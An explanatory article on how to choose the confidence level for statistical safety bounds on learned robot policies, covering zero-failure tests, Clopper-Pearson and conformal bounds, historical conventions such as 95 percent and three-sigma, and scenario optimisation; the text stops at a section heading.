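# Choosing the confidence level for a safety bound on a learned policy

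## What a confidence level on a safety bound means

A learned policy is a rule, obtained by training on data, that chooses the actions of a system such as a car or a robot arm. Some policies can be mathematically proved safe, but *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues, 2024) points out that the proof methods put strict limits on the structure of the policy and the model of its surroundings. For most neural networks, the evidence of safety comes from running the policy many times and counting failures. An engineer uses the count to compute a safety bound, which is an upper limit on the failure probability p, the unknown chance that a run under stated conditions violates the safety requirement. The bound holds only at a stated confidence level, which someone has to choose. That level is often 95 percent by convention, but the mathematics doesn't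 require it.

A robot arm moves glassware between two benches. Its makers test the policy in 59 rollouts, resetting the scene each time. A rollout is one complete run, scored as a success or a failure. All 59 succeed, but the arm could still fail sometimes. A policy that fails once in a hundred runs would produce 59 straight successes 55 percent of the time, and one that fails once in twenty would do so about 5 percent of the time.

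The usual statement is that, with 95 percent confidence, the arm's failure probability is at most 5 percent. The two numbers add up to 100 by coincidence, which makes it easy to confuse "95 percent safe" with "95 percent confident". The 5 percent is the tolerated failure rate, ε, the largest failure probability that the people responsible will accept for this use. The 95 percent is the confidence level, 1−δ, which describes how often the procedure behind the bound gives a valid one; δ is the procedure's error rate. In *CORE-RL*, a procedure for accepting or rejecting policies that a vendor supplies as a sealed black box, GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) certify at 90 percent confidence against a failure limit of 5 percent. They treat the limit as a matter of risk tolerance and the confidence level as a matter of how much a finite sample can establish.

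The same 59 successes give a different upper bound on the failure probability at each confidence level: 1.2 percent at 50 percent confidence, 3.8 percent at 90 percent, 7.5 percent at 99 percent, and 11 percent at 99.9 percent. The arm is the same in every case, and the data do not determine which confidence level and bound to quote.

### The zero-failure rule

These figures all come from one short calculation. A policy with failure probability p succeeds in a single rollout with probability 1−p, and in N independent rollouts with probability (1−p)^N. Suppose the policy is unsafe, so that p is greater than ε. Its chance of a clean record is then below (1−ε)^N. If the tester picks N large enough that

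(1−ε)^N ≤ δ,

an unsafe policy passes with probability at most δ, and the tester who concludes "p ≤ ε" from N straight successes follows a rule with an error rate no higher than δ. This is a zero-failure test. Taking logarithms gives the number of rollouts it needs, N ≥ ln δ / ln(1−ε), rounded up. Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023), in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, derive the same minimum for simulated robots.

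| Tolerated failure rate ε | Confidence level 1−δ | Rollouts needed, all successful |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 50 percent | 14 |
| 5 percent | 90 percent | 45 |
| 5 percent | 95 percent | 59 |
| 5 percent | 99 percent | 90 |
| 5 percent | 99.9 percent | 135 |
| 0.1 percent | 95 percent | 2,995 |
| 0.1 percent | 99.9 percent | 6,905 |

Raising the confidence level, 1 − δ, takes far fewer extra rollouts than lowering the bound on the failure rate, ε. When ε is 5 percent, cutting δ by a factor of ten adds about 45 rollouts, however small δ already is. Cutting ε from 5 to 0.1 percent multiplies the total number of rollouts by about fifty. For small ε, the total is about 3/ε at 95 percent confidence and 7/ε at 99.9 percent.

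Rollouts are harder to collect when each one occupies a real robot and a person to reset it. Vincent and colleagues observe that robotics researchers commonly evaluate policies with fewer than 50 rollouts. Even if all 50 succeed, they cannot show with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 5 percent. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), a paper on using language models to generate robot policies, bases each success rate on ten trials. Its table gives a 95 percent interval of 72 to 100 percent for ten successes out of ten. The table uses the Wilson interval, an approximate method that does not always reach its stated confidence level. An exact two-sided interval would start at 69 percent.

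### When some rollouts fail

Few policies have clean records, and a tester needs a bound for the others too. The standard one is due to Clopper and Pearson, who published it in 1934. Given k failures in N rollouts, with k less than N, the upper bound is the value of p at which k or fewer failures would occur with probability exactly δ:

Σ (from j = 0 to k) C(N, j) p^j (1−p)^(N−j) = δ,

where C(N, j) is the number of ways to choose j rollouts out of N. With k = 0 the sum shrinks to (1−p)^N and the zero-failure rule comes back. The argument for its validity is much the same as before. The bound can fall below the true failure probability only when the number of failures is so low that the policy had less than a δ chance of doing that well, and such lucky batches make up less than a δ share of all batches.

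Suppose the arm drops one glass in its 59 rollouts. At 95 percent confidence the equation becomes

(1−p)^59 + 59p(1−p)^58 = 0.05.

At p = 5 percent, the left side is 0.199. A policy that fails one time in twenty would therefore do this well or better in a fifth of all tests, so the tester cannot rule it out. The left side falls to 0.05 at p = 7.8 percent, which is the bound. The one broken glass raised the bound from just under 5 percent to 7.8 percent. To get it back below 5 percent, the makers would have needed a test of 93 rollouts with no more than one failure.

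GS and colleagues tabulate how many test episodes it takes to certify, with 90 percent confidence, that a policy's failure rate is below 5 percent. Certification takes 45 episodes if none fails, 77 with one failure, 105 with two and 132 with three. With a hundred failures it takes 2,275 episodes, an observed failure rate of 4.4 percent. More testing is needed when a policy's true failure rate is close to the limit, because it is harder to show which side of the limit the rate is on.

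The Clopper-Pearson bound usually holds with somewhat more than the stated confidence because failures come in whole numbers. Vincent and colleagues remove this excess by adding a random number between 0 and 1 to the count of successes, which gives a slightly tighter bound that holds with exactly the chosen confidence. They used it on a real robot arm that had learned to pour ice from a red cup into a sink. With unfamiliar objects on the table, none of them red, the arm succeeded in 38 of 50 rollouts (76 percent), and the 95 percent lower bound on its success probability was 64.1 percent. With a second red object in view, it succeeded in 4 of 50, and the lower bound was 3.5 percent. They also computed how far a lower bound from 50 rollouts falls below the true success probability on average, which is 11.8 percentage points in the worst case. A valid bound can therefore still be a poor estimate,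 which is a good reason to report the number of rollouts beside it.

### Confidence, coverage and probability

Engineers use percentages for three different kinds of statement. Confidence, in the sense used so far, describes how a procedure performs over many imagined repetitions. Vincent and colleagues ran such repetitions in simulation for a four-legged robot. They first ran one policy 10,000 times to learn its failure probability almost exactly. Then they drew 1,000 fresh batches of 100 rollouts, computed a bound from each batch with δ set at 20 percent, and compared the bounds with the true value. Some bounds fell below it, as the theory allows, but no more than a fifth did. A real tester has only one batch and one bound, which is either right or wrong. The confidence level describes how often the method that produced the bound is right in the long run.

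The confidence level is a property of the procedure, so it depends on things the data don't record, such as the plan for when to stop. Vincent and colleagues warn against running rollouts until enough favourable outcomes have come in, but GS and colleagues suggest saving effort by adding episodes only while certification still looks feasible. Applying that advice naively to their own table breaks the guarantee. Suppose a tester accepts after 45 clean episodes, but on seeing exactly one failure continues to 77 and accepts if there is no second failure. A policy that fails 5 percent of the time passes this test 14.5 percent of the time, more than the 10 percent that the stated 90 percent confidence allows. A tester who wants to stop early should use a confidence sequence, which gives bounds that stay valid under repeated looks at the data.

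Coverage concerns the next outcome. Conformal prediction, a family of methods popular in robotics, outputs a set of possible outcomes for the next case and guarantees how often the set will contain the actual one. For the arm, a conformal rule could predict "success" after 59 clean rollouts and "success or failure" after any other record. The predicted set will then contain the outcome of the 60th rollout with probability at least 59/60, or 98.3 percent, whatever the arm's failure probability. This holds even for an arm that fails half its runs, because such an arm almost never produces 59 clean rollouts, and the prediction "success or failure" cannot be wrong. The 98.3 percent is an average over all the records that the arm might have produced, including those that lead to the useless prediction "success or failure".

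Coverage is attractive because it needs weaker assumptions and often less data. The survey *Conformal Methods for Quantifying Uncertainty in Spatiotemporal Data* (2022) reports that coverage needs on the order of 1/ε samples, while a guarantee from classical learning theory that holds with probability 1−δ needs on the order of 1/ε². For the pass-or-fail tests discussed here, the saving is much smaller than this comparison suggests, because the number of samples required by the zero-failure rule also grows only as 1/ε.

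Most people want "95 percent" to mean a third thing, the probability that this arm is safe given these 59 successes. That is a Bayesian probability, and computing it requires a prior, a statement of how likely each value of p was before the test. Run-time safety confidence, which some systems use to decide when a backup controller takes over, is a probability of this kind. If every value of p from 0 to 1 was equally likely beforehand, the probability that p is at most 5 percent is 95.4 percent after 59 successes. This is close to the confidence level, so the distinction makes little numerical difference under this prior.

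The agreement disappears with a different prior. Suppose a laboratory submits a thousand policies to the 59-rollout test, of which 900 fail 6 percent of the time and 100 fail 1 percent of the time. About 23 of the unsafe policies and 55 of the safe ones pass. About 30 percent of the certified policies are therefore unsafe, even though the test passed fewer than 5 percent of the unsafe policies, as intended. A tester who reads the confidence level as the probability that a certified policy is safe would expect at most 5 percent of the certified policies to be unsafe.

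### A dispute over conformal safety certificates

The difference between coverage and confidence has already led to a published dispute. Training-conditional conformal prediction, a variant that Vladimir Vovk analysed in 2012, has a two-layer guarantee. With probability at least 1−δ over the calibration data, the predicted set will contain the next outcome with probability at least 1−E, where E is a miss rate fixed in advance. This guarantee closely resembles a safety bound, and several robotics papers have used it as one. Coppola and Mazo (2025), in *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals*, object that it does not estimate the failure probability.

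Their example uses two rollouts. Suppose E is 80 percent. The method predicts "safe" if at least one rollout was safe, and "safe or unsafe" if both failed. Vovk's theorem then gives a confidence of 0.8², or 64 percent. Now suppose the policy's true failure probability is 85 percent, and one rollout fails while the other succeeds. The prediction is "safe", but a claim, made with 64 percent confidence, that the policy fails at most 80 percent of the time would be false, because it fails 85 percent of the time. The theorem still holds, because both rollouts fail in 72 percent of cases, and the predicted set then contains both outcomes. Coppola and Mazo write that the method reaches its confidence level "by making trivial predictions sufficiently often".

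On this ground Coppola and Mazo call three lines of work incorrect, including the claim by Vincent and colleagues that conformal prediction on pass-or-fail data reduces to the Clopper-Pearson bound. Their warning is useful, but the verdict seems too broad. A procedure with 64 percent confidence may be wrong 36 percent of the time, so one false announcement does not refute it. For one failure in two rollouts, Clopper-Pearson at 64 percent confidence also gives a bound of 80 percent, which is just as wrong about this policy. If the tester instead treats "safe or unsafe" as a refusal to certify, the policy in the example gets a certificate only when at least one of its two rollouts succeeds. This happens 28 percent of the time, within the 36 percent allowed, so the test is valid, and it is equivalent to the binomial test. The failure bound in the simulation paper does not depend on this point,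 since Vincent and colleagues prove it directly from the binomial distribution. For someone certifying a controller, Coppola and Mazo's advice to use a binomial interval is still safer, because the interval's percentage refers to p and needs no reinterpretation.

### Accepting an unsafe policy and refusing a safe one

A tester can err by accepting a policy whose failure probability exceeds ε or by refusing one whose failure probability is below ε. The confidence level caps the risk of accepting an unsafe policy, but not the risk of refusing a safe one. Vincent and colleagues state as a theorem that a tester who accepts whenever the bound is at or below ε will accept an unsafe policy with probability at most δ. For example, a bound of 7.5 percent is valid for an arm that fails 1 percent of the time, but a tester using that bound would still refuse to allow the arm into the laboratory.

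For zero-failure tests with a 5 percent limit, both risks follow from the formula (1−p)^N.

| Confidence level | Rollouts | Chance of accepting a policy that fails 6 percent of the time | Chance of refusing one that fails 1 percent of the time | Chance of refusing one that fails 0.1 percent of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 14 | 42 percent | 13 percent | 1.4 percent |
| 90 percent | 45 | 6.2 percent | 36 percent | 4.4 percent |
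| 95 percent | 59 | 2.6 percent | 45 percent | 5.7 percent |
| 99 percent | 90 | 0.4 percent | 60 percent | 8.6 percent |
| 99.9 percent | 135 | 0.02 percent | 74 percent | 13 percent |

At 99.9 percent confidence, the test rejects three out of four policies that are five times better than required. Whether that is a fault depends on what happens when a policy is rejected. If the work then falls to a technician who breaks more glass than the arm would, rejecting the policy leads to extra breakage every day.

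In *CORE-RL*, one policy for a simulated car failed in 4.60 percent of 10,000 episodes, against a limit of 5 percent. GS and colleagues wanted their 90 percent confidence to cover nine noise settings at once, so they divided the 10 percent error rate by nine, which put each single bound at about 98.9 percent confidence. The bound for this policy was 5.10 percent, so they rejected it. At 90 percent confidence for that setting alone, the bound would have been about 4.9 percent and the policy would have passed.

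A tester can reduce wrongful refusals without lowering confidence only by running more rollouts and allowing some of them to fail. The 93-rollout test that allows one failure gives the same 95 percent confidence as 59 rollouts with no failures, and it reduces the chance of refusing the policy that fails 1 percent of the time from 45 percent to 24 percent.

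## The case for conventional levels such as 95 and 99.9 percent

Most testers pick a confidence level that other people already use. The familiar levels come from agriculture, factory inspection, reactor licensing and the reuse of old software. People in each field chose them for a particular decision of their own, not for deciding whether to deploy a learned policy.

### From field plots to factories

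In the early 1920s, the statistician Ronald Fisher worked at Rothamsted, an English agricultural research station where experimenters compared fertilisers on plots with varying soil. They needed a way to tell a fertiliser's effect from chance differences between plots. In *The arrangement of field experiments*, Fisher (1926) imagined an acre of manured land that yielded 10 percent more than an untreated acre beside it. If the two acres had never differed by that much in twenty years of identical treatment, he would consider the result on the verge of significance. He set his threshold at one chance in twenty, but accepted that others might prefer one in fifty or one in a hundred.

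Three years later Fisher called once in twenty "an arbitrary, but convenient, level of significance". He used it to discard weak experiments. *On the past and future of null hypothesis significance testing* (2023) points out that one significant result did not amount to a discovery, since Fisher regarded a fact as established only when a well-designed experiment rarely failed to reach significance. His standard therefore depended on repetition. If a useless fertiliser has a 5 percent chance of passing one trial, it has a 0.25 percent chance of passing two independent ones. A controller usually gets one acceptance test before deployment, so a tester who uses Fisher's 5 percent without the repetition applies a weaker standard than he did.

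Some of Fisher's contemporaries wanted a stricter threshold. George Udny Yule's textbook, *An Introduction to the theory of statistics*, measures deviations in probable errors, each about two-thirds of a standard deviation. Chance produces a deviation of more than three probable errors about once in 23 trials, which is close to Fisher's threshold, but the textbook advises against great confidence until a deviation exceeds four. For simplicity, it recommends a limit of three standard errors, where the odds against a larger deviation arising by chance are about 370 to 1.

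These odds come from the normal curve, which has 95.4 percent of its values within two standard deviations of the mean and 99.7 percent within three. Walter Shewhart, an engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, introduced the three-sigma limit to factories in the 1920s. He plotted measurements from a production line and looked for a fault whenever one fell outside the limits. Inspectors would search for nonexistent faults if the limits were too tight and miss real ones if they were too loose. Shewhart chose three standard deviations because experience had shown it to be economical, so his number was based on the costs of error, though specifically those in making telephone equipment.

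A safety bound is one-sided, so its percentages differ from the two-sided ones. A normal variable exceeds its mean by more than two standard deviations 2.3 percent of the time and by more than three standard deviations 0.13 percent of the time, which gives one-sided levels of 97.7 and 99.87 percent. The 99.87 percent level is probably the closest thing to a traditional basis for using 99.9 percent.

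### Reactors and the 95/95 criterion

In 1941 the statistician Samuel Wilks worked out how many items a manufacturer must measure before the extremes of the sample can serve as limits for the rest of production, whatever the shape of the distribution. The largest measurement falls below the 95th percentile only if all the others do too, so the arithmetic is the same as in the zero-failure test. After 59 measurements, the manufacturer can claim with 95 percent confidence that at least 95 percent of production lies at or below the largest measured value. Setting limits on both sides takes 93 measurements.

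Nuclear engineers apply Wilks's formula to computer simulations of accidents. When a reactor loses its coolant, the metal cladding around the fuel heats up, and US rules limit its peak temperature to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit. An analyst who is unsure of the simulation's inputs draws them at random 59 times, runs the simulation each time, and takes the highest temperature as the "95/95" value. If that value is below the limit, the analyst can say with 95 percent confidence that at least 95 percent of the possible simulated outcomes are also below the limit.

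In the nuclear case, the remaining 5 percent matters only after a loss of coolant, which is rare. If a reactor had such an accident once in 10,000 years, and one accident in twenty went over the limit, the limit would be exceeded once in 200,000 years. A robot arm that meets the same 95/95 standard in ordinary rollouts may fail in 5 percent of all its runs, which is ten failures a day if it makes 200 runs a day.

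### Operating hours for old software

An annex to IEC 61508, the international standard for the safety of electronic control systems, addresses whether an engineer may use software in a safety function on the strength of its past record in service. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, set out the required record at 95 and 99 percent confidence. To claim fewer than one failure per 100,000 hours, the engineer needs 300,000 failure-free hours for 95 percent confidence and 460,000 for 99 percent. These are 34 and 52 years of continuous running, although the engineer can add up the hours from several copies. The most demanding of the standard's four levels, one failure per 100 million hours, requires a thousand times as many hours.

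In a footnote, Ladkin and Littlewood decline to endorse either confidence level for general use and say that others might suit a particular case. Their main worry is that, as assessors had told Ladkin, many developers want to "put in the numbers" from their logs and read off a safety level without checking whether the calculation applies to their software.

The formula requires that failures occur independently and at a constant rate, that users have noticed every failure, and that future inputs follow the same distribution as past ones. These conditions often don't hold. Ladkin and Littlewood describe software whose developer was sure that it did not depend on satellite navigation signals. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working as intended. Running the software with GPS available would not have revealed this dependence, however many hours passed without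 trouble.

*Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, a textbook chapter that criticises the same annex, rules out accepting a slightly different operating environment in return for claiming less confidence. Software behaves very differently on either side of a branch in its code, so a small change in its inputs can produce a large change in its failure rate. A neural network may vary more smoothly in places, but the ice-pouring arm nearly always failed with a second red object in view, so relying on that smoothness is risky.

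### How the levels reached learned policies

Sigma limits entered learned control through models that estimate the uncertainty of their predictions. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that engineers fit to recorded motion, gives a mean and a standard deviation for each prediction. Designers commonly keep the system two or three standard deviations away from danger, but the corresponding levels of about 95 and 99.7 percent apply to single predictions. If a run contained 100 predictions with independent normal errors, all the errors would fall within two standard deviations in fewer than 1 percent of runs, and within three in 76 percent. Real errors within a run are correlated, so the true figures will differ, but a three-sigma margin at each step does not give 99.7 percent confidence in the whole run.

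A second line of work made the confidence level an explicit input. In 2015 Philip Thomas, Georgios Theocharous and Mohammad Ghavamzadeh published a method called high-confidence off-policy evaluation. It estimates how well a new policy would perform from records of an old one, so that nobody has to run the new policy before there is evidence for it. Suppose the old policy chose each action a in situation s with probability π_old(a|s), and the new one would choose it with probability π_new(a|s). The method multiplies the score of each recorded run by

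w = Π (over the steps t of the run) π_new(a_t|s_t) / π_old(a_t|s_t).

Runs get a larger weight if the new policy would produce them more often than the old policy. The average weighted score is an unbiased estimate of the new policy's average score if the old policy had some chance of taking every action the new one would take.

To turn the estimate into a bound, the user sets δ and subtracts a margin. The simplest margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality. If every weighted score lies between 0 and b, the true average is at least

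(observed average) − b √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

with confidence 1−δ, where n is the number of runs. For scores between 0 and 1 and no reweighting, a margin of 0.05 at 95 percent confidence takes about 600 runs. Now suppose the new policy takes, with probability 0.9, actions that the old one took with probability 0.5. Over ten steps the weight can reach 1.8^10, or 357, and the same margin takes about 76 million runs. Raising the confidence to 99.9 percent multiplies either total by only 2.3. Thomas and colleagues derived a tighter bound that limits the influence of very large weights. Even so, a user of these methods has more to fear from a new policy that differs greatly from the old one than from a demanding δ.

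### Algorithms that may return no solution

Thomas and several colleagues extended the idea in 2019 to what they called Seldonian algorithms, after a character in Isaac Asimov's fiction. The user defines a measure g of undesirable behaviour, positive when the behaviour is unacceptable, and chooses δ. A Seldonian algorithm must then satisfy

Pr( g(alg(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where D is the training data and alg(D) is the model or policy that the algorithm returns. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, describe the usual design. The algorithm splits the data in two, trains a candidate on one part, and computes an upper bound on g from the other. It returns the candidate if the bound is at or below zero. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the user may keep the existing model.

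Under the guarantee, this refusal counts as safe by definition. That is reasonable when the existing controller is known to be acceptable, but not when that controller is the reason for seeking a replacement. The guarantee also does not limit how often the algorithm refuses, so an algorithm that always refused would satisfy it at any δ.

Chittepu and colleagues applied the framework to language models in a method called HC-RLHF, where the policy is the model and its action is a response to a prompt. They train one network on human comparisons to score how helpful a response is and another to score how harmful it is. A positive harm score counts as unsafe. During training, they require the average harm score to stay below zero by a margin that grows with the spread of the scores and the required confidence level. They inflate this margin because training evaluates many versions of the model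 on the same data, which makes the selected model look safer than it is. For the final test, they use held-out data and Student's t-distribution to compute an upper bound on the average harm score.

The experiment used a δ of 10 percent and ran the procedure 30 times on a small model, Qwen2-1.5B, with training sets of 1,000 examples. None of the 30 returned models was unsafe. If the trials were independent, the rate of unsafe results would be at most 9.5 percent at 95 percent confidence, slightly below the 10 percent that δ allows. But the 30 training sets were resamples of the same data, so the trials were not fully independent. Every candidate also passed its safety test, so the experiment did not show whether the test would reject an unsafe one.

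A further experiment tested five harm limits, tightening from 0 to −12, with 72,000 training examples and 4,000 held out. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF, an earlier method without the final test, missed the two strictest. The comparison was run once. On 100 new prompts, GPT-4 preferred the HC-RLHF responses for harmlessness in 46 cases and the Safe RLHF responses in 29, with 25 ties.

The guarantee covers an average, so it does not limit how often the model gives a harmful response. In the comparisons with Safe RLHF, the harm model itself rated 1 to 3 percent of the HC-RLHF responses as unsafe. Chittepu and colleagues also note that the guarantee assumes the mix of prompts is the same in use as in training. The design would carry over most directly to a controller if g were defined as the failure probability minus ε. The final test would then be a binomial test on fresh rollouts.

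### Levels in current practice

Robot researchers who report a confidence level at all tend to use 95 percent. Vincent and colleagues used it throughout their work on behaviour cloning, in which a robot learns a task by imitating human demonstrations. They bound both the chance of success and the whole distribution of a numerical score. The bound on the distribution adds a fixed margin to the fraction of rollouts that scored at or below any given value. With 40 rollouts and 95 percent confidence, a standard inequality gives a margin of 19 percentage points, and their version is slightly tighter. If 10 percent of the rollouts scored at or below some value, a user could be 95 percent confident that no more than about 29 percent of all runs would do so. At 99.9 percent confidence, the margin would grow to about 29 points.

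They checked the stated confidence on five simulated tasks, such as lifting a cube and hanging a tool, after changing the colour of an object or the background. For each task they computed 100 bounds on the success rate, each from 40 new rollouts. Between 90 and 97 of the 100 bounds held, depending on the task. If the stated confidence were correct, a given task would have 90 or fewer bounds hold about 3 percent of the time. At least one of the five tasks would do so about 13 percent of the time, so the lowest result is not alarming.

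Vincent and colleagues also compared two robot policies, RT-2 and VC-1, using published results from three kinds of task. They computed a lower bound for RT-2 and an upper bound for VC-1, each at 97.5 percent confidence, so that both would hold together with at least 95 percent confidence. The bounds did not overlap in any of the three comparisons, so they concluded each time that RT-2 was better. Because each conclusion has a 5 percent error rate, the guaranteed confidence that all three are right is only 85 percent.

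*CORE-RL* (GS and colleagues, October 2026) uses a 90 percent confidence level, but that level covers nine noise settings at once. For any single setting, it is therefore stricter than the 95 percent bounds on the robot arm.

GS and colleagues tested twelve policies, four in each of three simulated environments, with 10,000 episodes per policy and setting. Without added noise, two of the twelve met the 5 percent limit. One controlled a four-legged "ant" and failed in 0.81 percent of episodes, with an upper bound of 1.04 percent. The other steered a simple robot to a goal and failed in 2.87 percent, with a bound of 3.28 percent. Nine of the ten rejected policies failed in more than 7 percent of episodes, and the tenth was the simulated car that narrowly missed certification. If they had required 99.9 percent confidence across the nine settings, the two passing bounds would have risen to about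 1.2 and 3.5 percent, and all twelve verdicts would have stayed the same.

The test conditions had a much larger effect. With the strongest Gaussian noise on both its sensors and its actions, the goal-seeking robot failed in 68 percent of episodes. The certificates for average reward also show that a bound can be valid at a high confidence level and still provide almost no information about the robot. With slight noise on its actions, the same robot averaged a reward of 21.7, but its certified lower bound was −278. GS and colleagues used Hoeffding's inequality, whose margin grows with the range of possible rewards, and their figures imply that they assumed a range of about 20,000 points.

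### What a fixed level prevents

The best argument for a conventional level is that it keeps the tester from choosing the level after seeing the results. The robot arm that broke one glass in 59 rollouts does not meet the 5 percent limit at 95 percent confidence, but it does at 80 percent, and a vendor could quote that instead. If the vendor quotes 95 percent after no failures and 80 percent after one, a policy that fails 5 percent of the time would get a certificate in 20 percent of tests, about four times as often as under a fixed 95 percent rule.

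Vincent and colleagues advise testers to write down the number of rollouts and the rule for choosing starting conditions before the first rollout. The confidence level belongs in the same plan. A convention has an advantage over a private plan because outsiders can see when a tester departs from it. In a field where everyone uses 95 percent, for example, a buyer will ask why a certificate has a confidence level of only 80 percent.

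A shared level also makes results easier to compare. If two laboratories have the same clean record but one works at 90 percent confidence and the other at 99, the first reports a bound about half as large, and a customer might conclude that it has the safer arm. But the contrast between *CORE-RL* and the behaviour-cloning tests shows that laboratories also have to agree on whether the level covers one test condition or all of them together.

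Defenders of conventional levels add that the trials are practical to run. At five minutes per rollout, the 59-rollout test for 95 percent confidence takes about five hours, which a small laboratory can manage. The same test at 99.9 percent confidence would take only a little over eleven hours, so this argument favors 95 percent less than it seems to. The stronger practical objection to 99.9 percent is its high rate of wrongful refusals.

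A tester who fixes the confidence level can still get a favourable result in other ways. One policy for the simulated ant failed at its task in only 1.5 percent of episodes but broke the safety limit in 99.8 percent. A vendor who counted only task failures could have certified it at any conventional level. GS and colleagues prevent this by counting either kind of failure, but someone still has to choose the safety limit. They allowed a total safety cost of 100 per episode, while the training methods that penalised safety violations had a target of 25.

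### The charge of arbitrariness

Fisher admitted that his level was arbitrary and later objected to using it mechanically, writing in 1956 that no scientific worker applies one fixed level of significance from year to year and in all circumstances. In 1933, Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson had already left it to the investigator to balance the two kinds of error in their theory of testing, false acceptances and false rejections.

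The dispute resumed in psychology after many published findings failed to replicate. Daniel Benjamin and some seventy co-authors proposed in 2018 that claims of new discoveries should meet a threshold of 0.5 percent instead of 5. Daniël Lakens and more than eighty co-authors replied in *Justify Your Alpha* (alpha is the usual name for the error rate written here as δ). They argued that no single threshold suits every study, and that researchers should choose and defend an error rate for each one before collecting data.

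The objection is stronger for controllers than for psychology experiments. Vincent and colleagues observe that the ice-pouring arm's 38 successes in 50 rollouts would satisfy a user who requires a 60 percent success rate with 95 percent confidence. At 99 percent confidence, the Clopper-Pearson lower bound is 59 percent, so the arm fails. Whether the arm passes therefore depends on the confidence level, which convention would set at 95 percent whether the arm was pouring ice or acid.

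Defenders of a common threshold reply that a tester can tailor a justification as easily as a result. A vendor who needs 80 percent confidence can find reasons why errors do little harm, and a reader would have to audit those reasons for every certificate. This concern is realistic when a company tests its own product, because the company chooses the level and also profits from a pass. J. P. de Ruiter, who reviewed the exchange in 2019, found the arguments of Lakens and his co-authors unconvincing and favoured a lower significance threshold for everyone.

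The argument that a conventional level prevents after-the-fact choices is much weaker when a buyer or regulator sets the level before the test. The vendor then cannot adjust it, whether it is 95 percent or 97.3. Preventing such choices is therefore a reason to fix some level in advance, but it gives no reason to prefer 95 percent. A buyer who can justify a different level by the consequences of error can fix that one instead. A convention is still useful when nobody has such a justification, or when the tester does not know who will rely on the result.

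Laboratories can compare results without using a single confidence level for every decision. A laboratory can publish its bound at 95 percent alongside the number of rollouts, the number of failures and the rule for when to stop testing. A buyer of an ice-pouring arm who wants 99 percent confidence can then compute the 99 percent bound without running the robot again.

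## The case for pushing confidence to near certainty

Control engineers who design for random disturbances often set δ at one in a million or even one in a trillion, rather than choosing between 95 and 99 percent confidence. They then treat the bound as certain and argue only about the tolerated failure rate. The scenario approach, a method that Giuseppe Calafiore and Marco Campi introduced in the 2000s, makes this practical.

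### Designing against sampled conditions

Suppose the robot arm must lift its gripper over the glasses on the bench. Higher lifts take longer, so its designer wants the lowest height that clears nearly all the glasses. The designer measures N glasses, picked at random from those in use, and sets the height to clear the tallest one measured. By Wilks's formula, the chance that more than a share ε of all the glasses are too tall to clear is at most (1−ε)^N.

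Real designs have several variables, such as the gains that set how strongly a controller reacts to errors. The engineer independently draws N scenarios, each a combination of conditions such as load, friction and wind. A solver then finds the design that best meets the objective while satisfying the requirement in every scenario, and a theorem limits the chance that the design will violate the requirement in a new scenario. The problem has to be convex, which means that any blend of two acceptable designs is also acceptable.

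In a convex problem with n design variables, at most n scenarios determine the design, and the solver would return the same answer without the rest. The remaining N−n scenarios are therefore close to a fresh test that the design has passed. If a particular set of n scenarios led to a design that violates the requirement more than ε of the time, that design would pass the remaining scenarios with probability at most (1−ε)^(N−n). The engineer doesn't know beforehand which n scenarios will matter, so a cautious calculation multiplies this probability by the number of possible sets, C(N, n). With ten variables and ε at 1 percent, it takes about 7,700 scenarios to bring the product down to 5 percent.

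A sharper result brings this down to about 1,570. Calafiore (2016), in *On Repetitive Scenario Design*, gives the condition as

Σ (from i = 0 to n−1) C(N, i) ε^i (1−ε)^(N−i) ≤ δ.

This is the Clopper-Pearson sum with n−1 in place of the number of failures, so fitting ten design variables to the scenarios weakens the guarantee by as much as nine failures would in a test of a finished policy. The result holds for any distribution of conditions, even one the engineer doesn't know, as long as the scenarios come from it.

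Engineers often use a simpler formula, which gives a sufficient number of scenarios:

N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/δ) + n − 1).

With ε at 1 percent and ten variables, this is 200 × (ln(1/δ) + 9). The table compares it with the exact minimum and with a zero-failure test of a finished policy.

| Error rate δ | Scenarios from the formula, n = 10 | Exact minimum, n = 10 | Clean rollouts for a finished policy |
|---|---|---|---|
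| 0.05 | 2,400 | about 1,570 | 299 |
| 10^-6 | 4,564 | about 3,260 | 1,375 |
| 10^-12 | 7,327 | about 5,010 | 2,750 |

As in the zero-failure test, δ enters the formula only through its logarithm. From the first row to the last, δ becomes 50 billion times smaller, while the number of scenarios given by the formula only triples. By contrast, cutting ε from 1 to 0.1 percent at δ = 0.05 raises that number tenfold, to about 24,000. Zieglmeier, Recke and Hudoba de Badyn (2026), in *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control*, call the confidence parameter "inexpensive to tighten". Their paper and *Reduced Sample Complexity in Scenario-Based Control System Design via Constraint Scaling* (2024) both use n in the formula instead of n − 1, which adds 200 scenarios at ε = 1 percent.

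The values in use are very small because raising the confidence takes so little. *Scen-Opt* (2026), which presents a software toolbox for such problems, gives 10^-5 or 10^-6 as typical. *Near-Optimal Rapid MPC using Neural Networks* (2019), which covers training networks to stand in for a slower controller, suggests 10^-5 to 10^-8. Calafiore describes values as low as 10^-12 as common and calls the result "practical certainty".

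When δ is that small, a buyer can ignore it and consider only ε. A small δ also lets a company issue many bounds and be confident that all of them hold. If it issues 10,000 bounds at 95 percent confidence, it should be prepared for about 500 of them to be false. If δ is 10^-6 for each bound, it can be at least 99 percent confident that all 10,000 are true.

The theorem is poorly suited to learned policies because training a neural network is not a convex problem and the number of weights is large. Even if the theorem applied, a network with 10,000 weights would need about two million scenarios at ε = 1 percent. Researchers therefore tend to train first and use scenarios to fit whatever remains. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) describes one such method, in which an engineer first trains a controller and its safety certificate by any method, then solves a linear scenario problem for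 part of the certificate. When the policy is finished, nothing remains to fit, and the calculation is an ordinary binomial test.

### Three applications

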